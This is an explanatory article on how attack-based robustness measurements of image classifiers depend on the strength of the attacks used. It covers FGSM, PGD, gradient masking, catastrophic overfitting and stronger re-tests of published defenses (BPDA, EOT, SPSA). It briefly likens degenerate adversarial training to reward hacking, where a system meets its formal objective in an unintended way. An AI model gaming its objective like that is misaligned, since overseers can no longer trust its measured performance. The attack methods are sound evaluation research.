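# Why attack-based measures of neural network robustness depend on the attacks used

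## Attack success rate, distortion and the argument that they depend on the attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classification, in which a neural network uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class (cat, truck, the digit 7) and outputs the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change people can hardly see is enough to make such a network misclassify an image. They found it by searching for the change that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify the image.

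A model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer under such changes. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the model with a program that searches for adversarial examples, and recording how often the search succeeds or how large a change it needs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that these measurements depend on the strength of the attack as well as on the network, so a fragile network can look robust because the attack was weak.

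### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and we would learn nothing about the network. Every measurement therefore needs a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, describes a threat model in terms of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It adds that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

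An attacker may want to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Someone defending a malware detector, for instance, may care only about malicious programs that the detector classifies as harmless.

Capability usually means the size of the change. Researchers measure size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number:

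- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes;
- the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed at all.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows under the chosen norm. If pixel values range from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them because a network that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, and because a precise limit makes robustness computable in principle.

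A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but in many threat models can query the model and see either its probabilities or only its final answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers do. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

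### How an attack searches

Most white-box attacks use gradients. The network's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how steeply.

The cheapest attack computes the gradient once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

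x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This single step made one of the paper's networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. The method relies on the loss being nearly linear between x and x′. Where the loss curves, one large step can miss the points where the loss is high.

Iterated attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss and, if the total change exceeds the budget, moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Evaluators often start it from a random point near the original image. Carlini and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs, white-box attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. They also cite a case that needed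 a million steps. Stopping after 10 steps will therefore affect the measured robustness.

All of these searches need gradients that point in a useful direction. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack but adversarial examples still exist. It can arise by accident, for example when a defense rounds or compresses the image before classifying it, because rounding has no informative gradient. An attacker who knows about this step can work around it, perhaps by estimating gradients from repeated queries. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense.

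### What evaluators report

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, look for any change of size at most ε that causes an error, which produces success rates. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest such change, which produces distances.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, but papers differ in which inputs they count. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the formula in Cinà and colleagues divides by the whole dataset. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 45 of those. The ASR is 50% over the correctly classified images. Over the whole dataset, it is 55% if the 10 original mistakes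 count as successes that needed no change.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, 45% in this case. The term can refer to a true figure or a measured one. *RobustBlack* (2024) defines it as the true figure, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Running an attack gives the measured figure, the share that the model classified correctly under the changes that attack tried. If a model makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, its ASR and measured robust accuracy add up to 100%.

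Distortion is the size of the change in an adversarial example that an attack found. Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on that input, whether or not any attack finds it. Weng and colleagues write it Δmin. It ties the two kinds of measurement together, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, set out:

true robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with Δmin > ε

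Plotting this share for every ε gives a curve that starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls to zero. The curves of two models can cross, so which model is more robust may depend on ε, even when both curves are known exactly.

Evaluators have long treated attack success rate and distortion as properties of the model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, states that a higher success rate suggests a less robust model and that a higher distortion usually suggests a more robust one.

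### The argument of 2018

Weng and colleagues begin with two reasons for studying adversarial examples. Security research tries to build effective attacks, while robustness analysis tries to learn how much change a given network tolerates. These problems are separate in principle, because a network's tolerance is fixed once its training ends, whatever attacks anyone has invented. But researchers used attacks to measure that tolerance, so, in the paper's words, "network robustness is entangled with the attack algorithms used for evaluation".

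According to the paper, the capability of the attacks limits the analysis, so an evaluator cannot detect a weakness that the attack cannot reach. Dependence on the attack can also bias the analysis. The paper's example is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and retrain the network on them with the correct labels. The retrained network may resist the attack that generated the examples but remain vulnerable to others. Weng and colleagues instead proposed a score called CLEVER, which measures the network's robustness directly and requires no attack.

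In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues had already objected to researchers using the same algorithm to harden a network and to test it. They argued that such a network may have overfitted to that algorithm. They proposed a search based on linear programming, which found more adversarial examples than the older method they compared it with. Weng and colleagues correctly replied that the distances from this search still depend on an attack. A stronger attack does reduce the error, however.

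The same attack can also give different results depending on its parameters and implementation. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) describe an adversarial image as a function of the original image, the model and a set of attack parameters. They argue that success probability and average distortion cannot serve as measures of the model because both change with the parameters, and they add that papers rarely state the parameter values. Cinà and colleagues found that results also depend on the software library. Their benchmark scores an attack by how closely its results track the best results of all the attacks tested on the same model. One iterated attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. An evaluator who used the second library would have reported a much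 more robust network.

### Why the error runs in one direction

Dependence on the attack would matter less if the errors fell on both sides of the truth and cancelled out. They do not. Take one input and suppose that an attack returns an adversarial example at distance d. The smallest harmful change is then at most d, because here is a harmful change of that size. Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion. A lower bound is a distance below which no adversarial example exists, and in the notation of Weng and colleagues:

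β_L ≤ Δmin ≤ β_U

Any successful attack gives an upper bound, β_U, but a lower bound, β_L, requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change below a stated size alters the model's output on that input. Anyone can check an adversarial example by feeding it to the model, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works.

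The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. The evaluator counts an input as robust when the attack finds no adversarial example within ε, so the count includes every truly robust input and every fragile input on which the search failed. Measured robust accuracy therefore equals or exceeds the true figure. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high figure may reflect a strong defense or a weak attack, and that one cannot tell which from the figure alone.

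This holds only if the adversarial examples are genuine. An attack makes a model look less robust than it is if it exceeds the distortion budget, or if its changes vanish when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers to store the image. Bastani and colleagues reported that rounding errors affected 8.3% of the examples found on one set of images by the attack they used for comparison. Both faults are easy to detect, and careful evaluators check for them. The argument also applies only to the inputs tested, since results from a small test set can overstate or understate robustness on other inputs.

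Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned the gap into a formula. Let m_θ be a model with parameters θ, let ℓ be the loss, and let E stand for the average over inputs x with labels y. The true adversarial risk takes the worst allowed change to each input:

L(θ) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ]

Nobody can usually compute that maximum, because it ranges over every allowed version of every image. Evaluators substitute the one changed image f(θ, x, y) that their attack f returns, and obtain a surrogate risk:

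L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m_θ(f(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The difference is what the paper calls the model's obscurity to the attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

For every input, the image that f returns is one of the candidates in the maximum, so its loss is at most the maximum. Averaging preserves this inequality, so obscurity is never negative. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, obscurity equals measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy.

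Ordinary testing has no such bias. To estimate a model's average loss on unaltered images, an evaluator takes the mean over a random sample. The sample may be easier or harder than average, but the error isn't biased in either direction, and a larger sample reduces it. When the evaluator uses an attack, a larger sample improves the estimate of L̂ but doesn't close the gap between L̂ and L, because that gap comes from the attack's incomplete search on each image. Random testing can miss rare failures for a related reason. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

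Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true risk, but a second attack can give a lower bound. If one attack reduces a model's accuracy to 60% and another, under the same threat model, reduces it to 15%, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 45 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues used this method to re-test published image defenses.

### Averages over successful attacks

Mean distortion also depends on which images the attack succeeds on, because a failed attack returns no adversarial example and so leaves no distance to record. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, average over successes only, since "distortion makes no sense for a failure". Each recorded distance is an upper bound on the smallest distortion that would fool the network on that image, but the average is not an upper bound for the full set of images, because it leaves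 out those on which the attack failed.

If three images have minimum distortions of 1, 2 and 6, a perfect attack succeeds on all three with a mean distortion of 3. A weak attack might succeed only on the easiest image, at a distortion of 1.2, which is then its mean distortion over its successes. Judged by that mean, the network looks less robust than it is, but judged by the weak attack's success rate of one in three, it looks more robust than it is.

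Bastani and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and counted adversarial examples within 20 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. An older attack found them for 1.32% of test images, at a mean distance of 11.9. Their own attack found them for 7.15%, at a mean distance of 12.4. The stronger attack did worse on mean distance because it also succeeded on images where the network was harder to fool.

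A defense can produce the same effect. Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM on an MNIST network before and after training the network against FGSM. The attack's success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.15, but the mean distortion of the successful attacks also fell, from 5.02 to 4.53. A reader who saw only the distortions would conclude that the training had made the network less robust to FGSM.

The simplest fix is to count the failures too and plot the share of all images fooled within each distance, as Zhang and colleagues do. Another is to run the attack with no limit on distance. Its success rate should then reach 100%, and Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the single most useful number in this case.

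### Two linear models

A small example shows how an attack can reverse a comparison. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from its weights w and a constant b. It assigns one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary between the classes is a straight line for two inputs and a flat surface for more. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the smallest ℓ2 change that moves an input to this boundary as the distance between them, |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of the weights. *DeepFool* (2015) extends the calculation to several classes.

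Model A has weights (3, 4) and model B has weights (4.5, 0). Both give the input a score of 1, which is the margin. A's weights have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its minimum distortion is 1/5. B's weights have length 4.5, so its minimum distortion is 1/4.5, which makes B slightly more robust.

A second attack changes only the coordinate with the larger weight. On B it still finds the smallest change that works, because B ignores the other coordinate. On A the smallest change moves both coordinates, by 0.12 and 0.16. The attack changes only the coordinate with weight 4, so it needs a larger change of 1/4.

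| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (3, 4) | (4.5, 0) |
| True minimum ℓ2 distortion | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| Distortion the attack reports | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| Attack at ε = 0.23 | fails | succeeds |
| Does an allowed change at ε = 0.23 fool the model? | yes | yes |

A now looks more robust than B when measured by distortion. A also looks safe and B looks broken when measured by success rate at ε = 0.23, although that budget is large enough to fool both. Each measured distance is a correct upper bound, but the ranking reverses because the attack overestimates the distance by 25% for A and finds it exactly for B. If the attack had overestimated both distances by the same factor, the ranking would have stayed the same.

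A crude attack can still put the two models in the right order. A single step along the sign of the gradient moves both of A's coordinates equally and crosses A's boundary at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.202. On B, the same attack crosses at 0.222, the exact distance to the boundary.

### Level, ranking and incentive

The argument of Weng and colleagues thus contains three claims that need different evidence.

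The claim about level is that measured robustness is too high. The mathematics establishes the direction of this error but not its size, which could be anything from a fraction of a percentage point to all of the reported robustness. Only a stronger attack or a proof can determine how large the error is, and this matters most to someone deciding whether to deploy a particular model.

The linear example proves that an attack can rank models in the wrong order, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Finding out requires measuring at least two models with at least two attacks. In an early instance, Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet in two ways, once on examples from an older attack and once on examples from their own, stronger attack. The older attack found adversarial examples for 0.99% of images on the first network and 1.12% on the second, so the first looked marginally better.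 The stronger attack found them for 6.97% and 5.03%, so the second was clearly better. But the first network's lead under the older attack was only about 13 images in 10,000, and Bastani and colleagues described the two networks as similarly robust by that measure. The case is therefore better evidence that a weak attack can hide a real difference than that it can create a false one.

The claim about incentives is that designers who work to improve the measured number get better at defeating the test. Uesato and colleagues warn that models may optimize the surrogate risk instead of the true risk. Under their formula, a designer can lower L̂ by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for f to find, and both count equally toward the reported score. The second can happen unintentionally, either when the same attack supplies both the training examples and the test, or when a researcher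 tries several designs and keeps the one that scores best. Establishing the claim requires showing that a change to the model improved its result against the chosen attack but brought little or no improvement against a stronger one.

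## Adversarial training tested with the attack it was trained on

Weng and colleagues give only one example of biased analysis, which is adversarial training. They say that a network trained this way "can still be vulnerable to unseen attacks", but they cite no experiment to show it and don't say what kind of unseen attack they mean. Experiments from 2016 and 2017 strongly support their claim when the training attack takes a single step, as FGSM does. The bias is much smaller when the training attack is iterated, as PGD is.

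### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ]

The part after the outer minimum is the true adversarial risk, and training adjusts the weights θ to make it as small as possible. If this risk came close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network, because the inner maximum covers every such change.

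Developers approximate that maximum with an attack. For each batch of training images, the training program runs the attack on the current network, computes the loss on the changed images with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Danskin's theorem implies that if the attack has found the true maximum, adjusting the weights to lower the loss at that point also lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly for their networks, though the loss did fall steadily in their experiments.

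Each step of the attack requires computing another gradient. Training with an N-step attack therefore takes about N times as long as ordinary training, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). This makes one-step attacks attractive for training.

Training with an attack f lowers only the surrogate risk L̂(θ, f), and f uses the gradients of the network being trained to choose its changes to the images. Adjusting the weights therefore also changes the attack's output, so the surrogate risk can fall simply because the attack now returns harmless images.

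### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet and replaced half of each batch with adversarial examples. Their attack took one step toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the network's 77.6% on unaltered images.

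They then ran an iterated version of the attack with the same budget. Accuracy was 3.0% for the adversarially trained network and 1.8% for an ordinary one. Under a second iterated attack, which moves the input away from the correct class, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%. This fits the claim about incentives, which requires a large gain against the chosen attack and almost none against a stronger one.

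A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of the unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, and they argue that the network learns to recognize the label from the simple pattern that results. The effect disappeared in their experiments when the attack was iterated or did not use the correct label. They therefore advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM.

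*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label, which suggests that using the correct label does not fully explain label leaking. The paper argues that one-step training distorts the gradient, so that for some budgets a step along the gradient lowers the loss.

### How a network can spoil the attack

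Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that one-step training has two solutions with low training loss. In one, the network is robust to every allowed change. In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum, the loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to where the loss is high. A single large step then produces a harmless image, although harmful ones exist within the budget. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system maximizes its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

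They found signs of the degenerate solution in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The similarity between the two attacks' directions fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The gradients pointed in less useful directions but hadn't vanished, since their average length was greater than in the ordinary network.

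A network might also pass the test because it has memorized how to handle one kind of perturbation. To check this, Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacked images to other networks. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the images made with the adversarially trained network and 39.2% of those made with an ordinary Inception v3. The adversarially trained network's perturbations were therefore weaker in themselves.

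Adversarial images made with Inception v4 raised the adversarially trained network's error rate to 36.3%, while attacking that network directly raised it to only 26.6%. An attacker with full access to the network could have used the same images, so the direct attack had missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist such transferred attacks.

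Tramèr and colleagues made the direct attack much stronger by adding a random step before the gradient step. The random step used half of the budget and moved the image away from the sharply curved region, and the gradient step used the other half. The attack still computed only one gradient, but the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. The error rate under the original attack was therefore at least 38 percentage points below the worst case. Two gradient steps gave an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a gradient first step.

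An MNIST network trained on the repaired attack scored over 90% against that attack but 18% against a 20-step PGD attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead proposed making some of the training examples with other, fixed networks, because adjusting the trained network's weights cannot weaken those examples. This improved resistance to transferred attacks, but white-box attacks with a random first step or several iterations remained about as effective as before.

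### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can nevertheless produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tested them with a PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% when FGSM started from the unaltered image during training, but 44.0% when it started from a random point within the budget. A network trained with 7-step PGD and the same speed improvements reached 50.7%. Both FGSM-trained networks scored about 85% on unaltered images, so testing on those images alone would not have distinguished them.

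Accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while the network continues to resist FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They suggest that it happens because FGSM, started from the unaltered image, moves each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the network learns to resist only those changes. In collapsed networks, PGD tended to find changes of intermediate size. Even with a random start, the network collapsed when FGSM took a step of twice the budget, which pushes the changes back to the edge of the allowed range.

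Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared collapsed and healthy networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy with a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of several attacks, and Gomes treats accuracy under it as the closest available estimate of true robustness.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
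| FGSM, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, healthy | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

An evaluator using only FGSM would rank the collapsed network first by a wide margin and the ordinary network above both robust ones. PGD reverses that order. FGSM creates a false difference of about 40 percentage points here, whereas the weak attack in the LeNet comparison mostly hid a real one.

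### Why the collapse occurs and how to detect it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, write that the field lacks a systematic explanation for the collapse. They compare it to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a trigger pattern in the image determine the network's answer. They report that collapsed networks have such patterns for distinguishing classes, which fits the account of label leaking by Kurakin and colleagues. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

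Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded an FGSM-trained network's weights every 100 batches. Between two recordings, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights remained robust throughout. Along a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore put almost no pressure on the network to reverse the change. This is a better explanation of why the network stays collapsed than of why the drift begins.

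To detect a collapse, Wong and colleagues run a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. For the network that had ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, stopping early preserved 38.9%. But this check is also an attack, so it can also be too weak. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against a 3-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, when 10-step PGD could fool the network on most images. In one collapse, accuracy stayed high even on the 10-step check on held-out images, while robustness on the test set disappeared.

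Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under the 10-step check falls by more than 8 percentage points. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, although Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Other remedies surveyed in *SORA* (2026) add random noise or adapt the size of the attack's step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step method that needs no noise and avoided collapse in every configuration tested with a budget of 8/255. With a noisy start and an additional training term, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A weak attack can therefore be enough for training, but a strong one is still needed to check whether the training worked.

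### When the training attack is iterated

Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and found a much smaller gap. Their CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate against the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% accurate against a 20-step version. Their MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against its 40-step training attack and 89.3% accurate against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Testing with the training attack still overstated robustness by about four percentage points in each case.

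They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept reaching similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The restarts suggest that gradient search is unlikely to find much worse adversarial examples, but they don't prove that none exist. The defense did hold up in later tests with stronger attacks, and exact verification of small MNIST networks confirmed that adversarial training had made them more robust.

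### A better search or a different threat model

An "unseen attack" can be a better search under the same threat model, such as the attack with a random first step from Tramèr and colleagues. If it finds an adversarial example within the original budget that the earlier attack missed, the earlier measurement wrongly counted that input as robust. An unseen attack can also make changes that the original threat model did not allow. Its success shows that the claim of robustness was narrow, but the original measurement may still be correct.

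*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) is an example of the second kind. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen dropped this limit and used an attack that keeps the ℓ1 and ℓ2 distortions small. At one setting, the attack fooled the network on 94.5% of images, but with an average ℓ∞ distortion of 0.97. They argue that the changes are hard to see and that the ℓ∞ limit is unrealistic. That is a reasonable objection to the threat model, but it doesn't refute the accuracy reported at 0.3.

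In a similar test, Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running an iterated attack. Accuracy fell to 65%, and to below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels. They called this "slightly extending the threat model". The same distinction applies to language models trained on known attacks.

A robustness measurement can sometimes be proved wrong without running a better attack. Mądry and colleagues point to a published result of 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. An attacker with that budget can turn any image into the same uniform gray, because no pixel needs to change by more than 0.5. The network must then give the same answer for every image, so it can be right about only one class.

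An evaluator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by measuring each new adversarial example in the original norm. An attack designed for ℓ2 may produce an image that is also within the ℓ∞ budget, and such an image refutes the ℓ∞ measurement as well.

Weng and colleagues argued in 2018 that attacks misstate minimum distortion, which they define separately for each norm. Establishing this requires a better search in the same norm, as in the one-step results, because an attack in another norm measures a different quantity. A measurement made without an attack would still depend on the threat model. For example, we couldn't use even the exact ℓ∞ minimum distortion of a digit to determine how far someone could rotate it before the network made a mistake.

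## Image defenses re-tested with stronger attacks in 2018

In early 2018, two groups independently re-tested published image defenses with stronger attacks at the same perturbation budgets. Uesato and colleagues tested five defenses, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine from a single conference. Most of these defenses lost nearly all their reported robustness, but adversarial training with an iterated attack did not.

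### Four defenses that collapsed

For each defense, Uesato and colleagues first repeated the kind of attack its designers had used, then attacked the complete system with the same budget. The budgets below are ℓ∞ limits on the 0–255 scale.

| Defense | Images and budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | below 10% |
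| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | below 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 51% |

In the first four rows, the original attack optimized its images against a substitute for the defended system, and such images may or may not fool the defended system itself. Uesato and colleagues point out that a fragile system can score anywhere from zero to its ordinary accuracy on this kind of test, depending on how closely the substitute resembles it.

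The guided denoiser is the simplest case. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed a second network in front of the classifier to remove adversarial noise. They trained it so that the classifier would produce similar outputs for the cleaned image and the unaltered one. Their system won a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, where the attackers did not know which defense they faced. For their "white-box" test, they used images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. But the denoiser is also differentiable, so an attacker can target both networks together. Uesato and colleagues did this with PGD and reduced accuracy to 0%.

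*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) also reports 0% accuracy, under unmodified PGD with a budget of 4. It notes that Liao and colleagues had conceded that the attacks they called white-box should be called oblivious, meaning that the attacker does not know about the defense. The competition result may still be correct for such attackers, but it doesn't support a claim of white-box robustness.

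Random resizing, part of the system that came second in that competition, resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border. Its designers tested it by attacking 21 fixed combinations of size and border at once. An image that fools the classifier under all 21 may not fool it under the combination drawn at test time. Uesato and colleagues drew a new combination for each gradient step, so their attack targeted the average over all combinations.

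JPEG compression obstructs gradients by rounding values, and PixelDefend obstructs them by processing each image in many steps. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that assigns a probability to every image, to replace each incoming image with a more probable one nearby. Gradients shrink toward zero when computed back through all of these steps, so PixelDefend's designers considered a gradient attack on the whole system impractical. The strongest attack they tried used FGSM on the undefended network and then transferred the resulting images to PixelDefend.

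The same generative model can serve as a detector that rejects improbable images. A detector set to reject 1% of unaltered images caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from an attack that didn't take the detector into account. It caught none of the examples Uesato and colleagues found by searching for images that were both misclassified and probable under the model.

### Searching without gradients

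To attack JPEG compression and PixelDefend, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimization method from 1992 that needs only the system's outputs. Let J(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that a negative value means an error. The attack draws a random pattern v, which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value. It then measures J after adding a small multiple δ of the pattern to the image and after subtracting it:

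g = v · [J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)] / 2δ

If J is nearly linear over this distance, the fraction is approximately the sum of J's slopes for all pixel values, each multiplied by that value's sign in v. Multiplying this sum by one value's sign in v gives that value's slope plus the other slopes with random signs. The other slopes cancel over many patterns, so the average of g approximates the gradient. The attack moves the image in the direction that lowers J, returns it to the allowed range if necessary, and repeats. Because δ has a finite size, the estimate can also reflect the jump when a value crosses a rounding threshold, which an exact gradient misses.

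SPSA is far less efficient than PGD where gradients are useful, and its strength depends on how many patterns it averages. Against an undefended ImageNet network, it left accuracy at 29% with 256 patterns per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192, the number Uesato and colleagues used for the re-tests. Attacking PixelDefend took so much computation that they tested it on 100 images instead of the usual 1,000, and they warn that a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

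### The control case

Uesato and colleagues did not expect PGD to miss adversarial examples for networks trained with PGD, but they checked one such network with SPSA. It was 51% accurate under SPSA and 47% accurate under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Combining the attacks would therefore lower the network's measured robust accuracy only to about 46.8%.

With the same dataset and budget, SPSA lowered PixelDefend's accuracy by at least 65 percentage points but barely affected the adversarially trained network. This shows that a network could withstand the budget, which a reader might have doubted if SPSA had reduced every system's accuracy to zero.

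The re-test also reversed the ranking of PixelDefend and adversarial training. Under the original kinds of attack, PixelDefend led by 75% to 47%, but after the re-test it trailed by more than 35 points. The original figures came from different attacks, transferred FGSM for one system and PGD for the other, but readers comparing published robust accuracies would have set these two figures side by side.

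### Three ways to obstruct a gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, unlike the masking a network can learn in one-step training.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because part of the system is not differentiable or because the calculation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is then zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real system forward but computed the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the obstructing step. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. When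 a transformation t returns an image close to its input, as compression does, the smooth function can simply be the identity. For a classifier m, this gives:

gradient of m(t(x)) at x ≈ gradient of m at t(x)

The substitution makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The substitution also has to be limited to the backward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward calculation too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

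Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80% under its designers' attack but 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training alone scored 47% at the same perturbation budget, so the encoding had appeared to add more than 30 points but actually made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the designers' comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one.

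Stochastic gradients vary because the defense makes random choices each time it runs. A step based on one draw may be useless for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over several draws. For a random transformation t:

gradient of E[m(t(x))] = E[gradient of m(t(x))]

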